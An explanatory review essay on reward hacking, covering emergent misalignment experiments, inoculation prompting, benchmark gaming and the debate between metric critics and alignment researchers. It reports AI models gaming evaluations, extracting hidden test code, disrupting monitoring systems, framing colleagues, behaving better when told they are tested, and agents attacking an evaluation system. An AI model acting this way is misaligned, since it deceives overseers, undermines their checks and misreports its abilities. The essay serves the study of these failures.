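The evidence that models trained to exploit flawed scoring will do the same on other tasks is fairly consistent. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* found that models trained where they could exploit flawed supervision sometimes also exploited flaws in other settings. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 artificial tasks whose prompts stated how the reward would be calculated. After training on examples of hacks that did only minor harm, models hacked other tasks much more often. Human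 reviewers found that 88% of the tasks with a hack available worked as intended, so a few faulty tasks are unlikely to explain a large increase.

Research on the second kind grew out of work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour brings out others.

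*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) reported that models that learned to hack programming tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. The researchers gave a model information about some hacks, either in its instructions or in extra training documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where those hacks worked.

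Outsiders couldn't check this on Anthropic's own models, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and made programming-contest problems vulnerable to three hacks. In one version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing them, and the later instructions didn't mention the hacks.

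When the instructions included the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. When the hacks appeared only in the documents, both Olmo models still learned to use them, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The researchers then gave the models six tests of misconduct. The table shows the average of all six and the individual results for two of them, which test whether a model disrupts a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague.

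| Model | Source of the hacks | Average | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
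| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the worst result, the 65% for framing a colleague contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points, since the average covers six tests. The two Olmo 7B runs differed only in their random starting conditions, but one framed the colleague far more often than the other. The first three rows aren't typical, because they are among the most misaligned runs the researchers found with the hacks in the instructions.

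To check whether some of this misconduct would have appeared without any hacking, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the hacks disabled. Among the models trained on documents, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after learning to hack than its comparison model did. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become slightly worse. With the documents and the instructions combined, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but behaved significantly better than its comparison model. The researchers conclude that reward hacking was easy to produce but wider misconduct was inconsistent.

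### Permitting the hack during training

An easy remedy is to say in the training instructions that exploiting the tests is allowed. A model that exploits them is then no longer disobeying, so training is less likely to teach it that it is a disobedient assistant. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*, and Anthropic has used it to train its models.

How well inoculation works depends a good deal on the wording of the instruction. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that drew more of the bad behaviour from the original model usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, used the insecure-code data and found that instructions mentioning "malice" almost eliminated the wider misconduct, while those that mentioned only being "evil" worked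 less well.

In the UK replication, inoculation gave no clear benefit. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the instruction, and models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague. But they ran each version only once, with a training setting they later suspected of reducing misconduct in general.

When inoculation does work, it may hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on the usual test questions but misbehaved again when their instructions resembled the ones from training, even if the new instructions meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" brought the misconduct back.

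Diluting the bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when Dubiński and colleagues asked for the answers in a code template like those in the training data, so a developer who ran only the ordinary questions could have judged the model safe.

Inoculation left less hidden misconduct when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably resembles these conditions more than the others, so the results may overstate its risk. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also found that inoculated behaviour remained accessible, but only in small Qwen2.5 models.

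### How artificial the experiments are

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the bad behaviour. Some researchers trained models on examples of it, so the models never had to discover a hack. In the UK replication, the researchers planted flaws in the tests and told the models about them. The 70,000 documents were also not mixed with other text, whereas such documents would make up a tiny share of a real training set. Golechha and colleagues reply that articles about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's training data and may have done so already.

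In the replication, training on the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported no such effect in its own model. Practising hacks may therefore account for less of the misconduct than the final scores suggest. The comparison runs with hacks disabled control for this, because those models were trained on the same documents, and Olmo 32B still became more misaligned when it could hack than when it could not.

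Tests of misconduct can overstate or understate it. The original versions counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues switched to a stricter judge. Models may behave better when they recognize a test. When the researchers told a reward-hacking Olmo 32B model that it was being evaluated, its misconduct fell by more than when they told it to act aligned. The differences were small, and they tested only one hacking model and one that had not learned to hack.

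## Two readings of gamed evaluations: overstated progress and unsafe optimization

Benchmark critics and alignment researchers both study scores that no longer measure what people think they measure, but they worry about different consequences. Benchmark critics ask whether a score supports the claims people make with it, and who is harmed if it doesn't. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, ask what a capable system will do if it is trained to maximize a flawed score.

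### The critique of metrics

In the 2000s the English health service set its hospitals targets for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but in a survey only 69% of patients said so. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, or moved stretchers into hallways and counted them as beds. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, use this case to argue that people will almost inevitably game a metric that has too much power over them. (The essay also circulates as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*.)

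Thomas and Uminsky also argue that any metric is only a proxy, and that metrics are biased towards the short term because clicks and quarterly earnings are easier to measure than trust. They add that technology companies collect many of their metrics on sites designed to be addictive, so the numbers reflect what people find hard to resist, which may not be what they would choose in a healthier setting. Training a deep learning model means adjusting it to improve some measure, which makes that measure a target by definition, so they expect AI to make the old problems with metrics worse.

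A metric can mislead even if nobody games it. In one study, researchers looked for the items in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. None of these is a plausible cause of strokes. The records showed only who had received a diagnosis, so their model had largely identified people who use a lot of health care.

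In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues applied this kind of criticism to benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability. Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. They argue that a score on a dataset can't establish a claim about general ability, because every dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices, while the claim covers an open-ended range of tasks and settings. This is a problem of *construct validity*, or how well a test represents what it is supposed to measure.

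GLUE and ImageNet were less general than their reputations suggested. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. About 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger benchmark would solve the problem, because it would still be incomplete.

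They are also concerned about power and harm. The people who build a dataset decide what counts. A good average can hide poor results for minority groups and help a company justify releasing a product. Companies also use the scores in marketing. In 2021 Microsoft called its model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, an "important milestone toward general AI".

### A flawed reward and a capable optimizer

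The alignment argument depends on a person or program optimizing for the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets out the argument's premises. Developers can't observe their true objective directly, so they train a model on a proxy built from people's ratings, other models' labels or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. At first, outputs improve as proxy scores rise, but this can stop being true under strong optimization, as Gao and colleagues found.

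The survey also cites a strict definition of reward hacking, under which optimizing the proxy must make true performance worse. This is narrower than the usual meaning in agent tests, where any unintended way of earning a score counts. A model that has memorized GSM8K's answers has an inflated score, but this is reward hacking in the strict sense only if the model's arithmetic has deteriorated. The sycophantic GPT-4o update probably qualifies, because OpenAI judged it bad enough to withdraw. An inflated score is enough to show that someone has overstated progress, but evidence for the alignment argument has to come from cases where optimization made the model worse.

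Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, claim that some distortion is inevitable. They adapt a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the AI version, an output has N qualities, the evaluator measures only K of them, and the agent has a limited budget of effort. The agent behaves as if the qualities had these weights:

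measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true importance, r is the weight the evaluator gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Unmeasured qualities have the lowest weights relative to their importance, so they get less effort than they should.

Suppose accuracy and pleasantness matter equally, with w = 1 for both, but the evaluator measures only pleasantness, with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives pleasantness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent spends 80% of its effort on pleasantness and 20% on accuracy. Compared with an even split, pleasantness rises by 26%, accuracy falls by 37%, and their total falls by 5%.

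The proof compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same budget, so it doesn't show that models get worse as they become more capable. If the budget in the example doubles, accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.63 and the total from 1.34 to 1.90, although the agent divides its effort just as badly. The basic model also assumes that each unit of effort improves only one quality, but better reasoning could make an answer both more accurate and more pleasant.

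Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows when agents use tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need testing. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities the tests cover falls towards zero. But this calculation counts every interaction equally, so the tests might still cover most of what matters.

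Finally, they conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will move from gaming an evaluation to damaging the evaluation system itself. They offer only a partial formal analysis of this conjecture. They connect it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it.

### Where the two literatures meet

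The two groups have read some of each other's work. In 2020 Thomas and Uminsky called reward hacking "a related issue" and cited a list of dozens of examples kept by the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna. In one of them, a copy of the Go-playing system AlphaGo learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. But Thomas and Uminsky noted that reward hacking usually refers to an algorithm's own behaviour, while they were mainly interested in systems where people and algorithms act together.

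Thomas and Uminsky also discussed the *quantilizer*, a proposal from alignment research. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted range of actions, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. This makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random choice from the whole range. If q is 10%, an exploit that would otherwise occur once in 10,000 attempts can occur at most once in 1,000. They pointed out that this sacrifices some performance and depends on knowing which range of actions is safe.

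"The Leaderboard Illusion" opens with Goodhart's sentence about statistical regularities collapsing under pressure. This is weak evidence of influence from alignment research, since alignment researchers and critics of metrics both took the idea from economics. When Singh and colleagues warn that developers may overfit to a single leaderboard, they cite work by Thomas and Uminsky and by Raji and colleagues, so on this point they build on the critique of metrics.

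Fleisig and colleagues draw more substantially on alignment research. Siththaranjan and colleagues derived their Borda count result while studying what reward models learn when people disagree. Developers often fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which the Arena also uses, so Fleisig and colleagues predicted that leaderboards would share the Borda count's known weaknesses. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an alignment researcher, is an author of both papers. But Fleisig and colleagues study dishonest people manipulating a ranking, and their argument holds whether or not the models pursue any goal.

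Alignment researchers have also asked whether their own field's benchmarks are valid. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined safety benchmarks whose scores track general capability. A higher score on such a benchmark may show only that the model is more capable.

Explicit claims that leaderboards encourage dangerous behaviour are more speculative. *What is LMArena actually measuring*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that Arena scores may increasingly reflect persuasiveness. Under an earlier forecast, the best scores would rise by about 159 points a year, which would have put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1384 and GPT-5 at about 1406. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1455, and the two versions of GPT-5 scored 1430 and 1442. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did badly on a test of whether models reinforce users' delusions.

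The post offers other explanations, including changes in the Arena's methods and new models that reason before answering. Arena scores also have no fixed zero point, so a change in the scale could put every new model above the old trend. That would not explain why Gemini exceeded the trend by more than GPT-5, but a few models are too little evidence that persuasion is the cause. Wen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because training a model on Arena votes led people to approve more wrong answers.

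*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) suggests a way to compare such cases without equating them. It separates the evaluator's flaws from the pressure that a search puts on them. If two systems use the same evaluator, the one that searches harder is more likely to find the evaluator's mistakes.

### Gamed scores as evidence of overstated progress

Sceptics use gamed benchmarks to challenge claims that AI is approaching human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that a machine with general intelligence is mathematically impossible. In their view, human intelligence comes from complex systems whose behaviour doesn't settle into stable statistical patterns. A model trained on past data is reliable only if new data follow the same patterns, so they conclude that no model can reproduce that intelligence.

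To answer the obvious objection that benchmark scores are rising, Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, evidence of contamination, the biases of judge models and the study by Singh and colleagues. They conclude that the audits substantially weaken the empirical case for general intelligence in machines. But they concede that a compromised test doesn't show that the ability is absent, and that models still improve, though less, on tests that resist contamination.

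This concession is important, and some of their evidence is out of date. They contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, though they acknowledge that Pro's tasks were harder. The best score on Pro had reached 80.3% three months before their paper came out. Faults in Pro inflated that score, but the early 23% is still weak evidence of what models can do now.

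Landgrebe and Smith also predict that models will fail on constantly renewed tests that resist optimization. Yet they are confident that any such test will itself become a target. If they are right about that, it is hard to see how anyone could check the prediction.

The way a model got an undeserved point also affects what the point shows. A memorized answer shows little except memory. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code in METR's tests, it didn't earn credit for the assigned task, but extracting the code took some skill. A sceptic can fairly subtract such points from the model's score, but can't treat the exploit as evidence of a weak model.

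### From a gamed test to a wider danger

Other researchers see these failures as small examples of what stronger optimization could do. Gamed evaluations are good evidence for two of their premises, that developers optimize for proxies and that proxies can fail under pressure. Their argument also assumes that more capable systems will exploit proxies in more harmful ways and that people won't notice or correct this in time, which is harder to support with leaderboards.

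People do most of the optimizing on a leaderboard. Meta's staff, for example, decided which version of Maverick to enter. *Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025) explains this behaviour as competition for the attention, inside and outside the AI community, that developers need to expand and sell their products. According to a summary in ZDNet Korea, written with the help of AI tools, Google's Demis Hassabis announced in May 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had come first on all of LMArena's leaderboards. The summary compares such rankings to newspaper circulation and television ratings.

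If Hind is right, a high Arena rank may be what a developer wants, even if it is weak evidence of the model's quality. In that case, the ranking serves the developer but fails the public. Disclosure rules and independent tests could help, whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem.

The amount of optimization pressure also differs. Choosing one of 27 private variants adds at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits, of information about voters' tastes to the released model. Meta had also tuned the Arena version for conversation, so the total was higher. In reinforcement learning, a million YES-or-NO verdicts can supply up to a million bits, though the real amount is much lower because many verdicts are predictable. Training can still find exploits that a person choosing between finished models would never try. An agent can also search for a weakness during the test.

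The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that this last kind of optimization can cause damage outside a test, since the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. The attack is much stronger evidence for the alignment argument than an inflated Arena score. But it happened during a cybersecurity test in which the agents were supposed to break into systems, so it doesn't show how often agents would do such things in ordinary work.

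People have repaired many of the known flaws. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and Zhao and colleagues trained a judge that almost never accepted their empty answers. Wang and Huang argue, however, that new forms of gaming tend to follow each repair, in areas nobody was monitoring. BenchJack's results partly support this. It usually found new exploits after a patch, but repeated patching eventually stopped it on two benchmarks.

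Researchers could document these flaws because they had something better to check against, such as an answer key, new questions or a careful reader. The known cases can't be used to estimate how common undetected failures are in work that nobody can check properly. That uncertainty is a reason to worry about such work, but it isn't evidence that the failures are already there.

The evidence on capability is mixed. Memorization inflates a strong model's score less than a weak one's, and some newer judges are less affected by padding. But the largest Qwen2.5 judge was easier to fool than the smallest one tested, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often. The cheating may be due to how OpenAI trained the model as much as to its capability. None of these results establishes the threshold that Wang and Huang conjecture.

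### Real progress with imperfect measures

A flawed measure can still guide real improvement. Despite their criticism, Raji and colleagues accept that the current deep learning movement depended on ImageNet, and that BERT, an influential language model, first demonstrated its success on GLUE. From the mid-1980s, shared tests helped researchers in speech recognition and machine translation make steady progress, because they could evaluate their systems every hour instead of twice a year. Those tests measured specific practical tasks, as Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to do. When Recht and colleagues tested image-recognition programs on new photographs, the programs ranked in nearly the same order as they had on ImageNet.

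Alignment researchers can accept all this. The gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments also rose before it fell, so years of real improvement don't guarantee that more optimization will help. But those experiments optimized against one fixed proxy, while researchers replace tests that have saturated or proved faulty. The history of benchmarks is therefore some evidence that people can keep making progress with imperfect measures, provided they keep finding better ones.

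Thomas and Uminsky also want to keep metrics. They recommend using several at once, along with qualitative accounts and the views of the people affected, because several measures together are harder to game. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and integrity.

In the example with accuracy and pleasantness, an evaluator that measured both and weighted them equally would remove the distortion. Wang and Huang assume that real tasks always have some unmeasured quality, so a better evaluator can reduce the loss but not eliminate it. The harm depends on which quality is unmeasured. Readers waste some time on long answers if nobody measures brevity, but a company may release software that doesn't work if nobody measures whether an agent reports its failures honestly.
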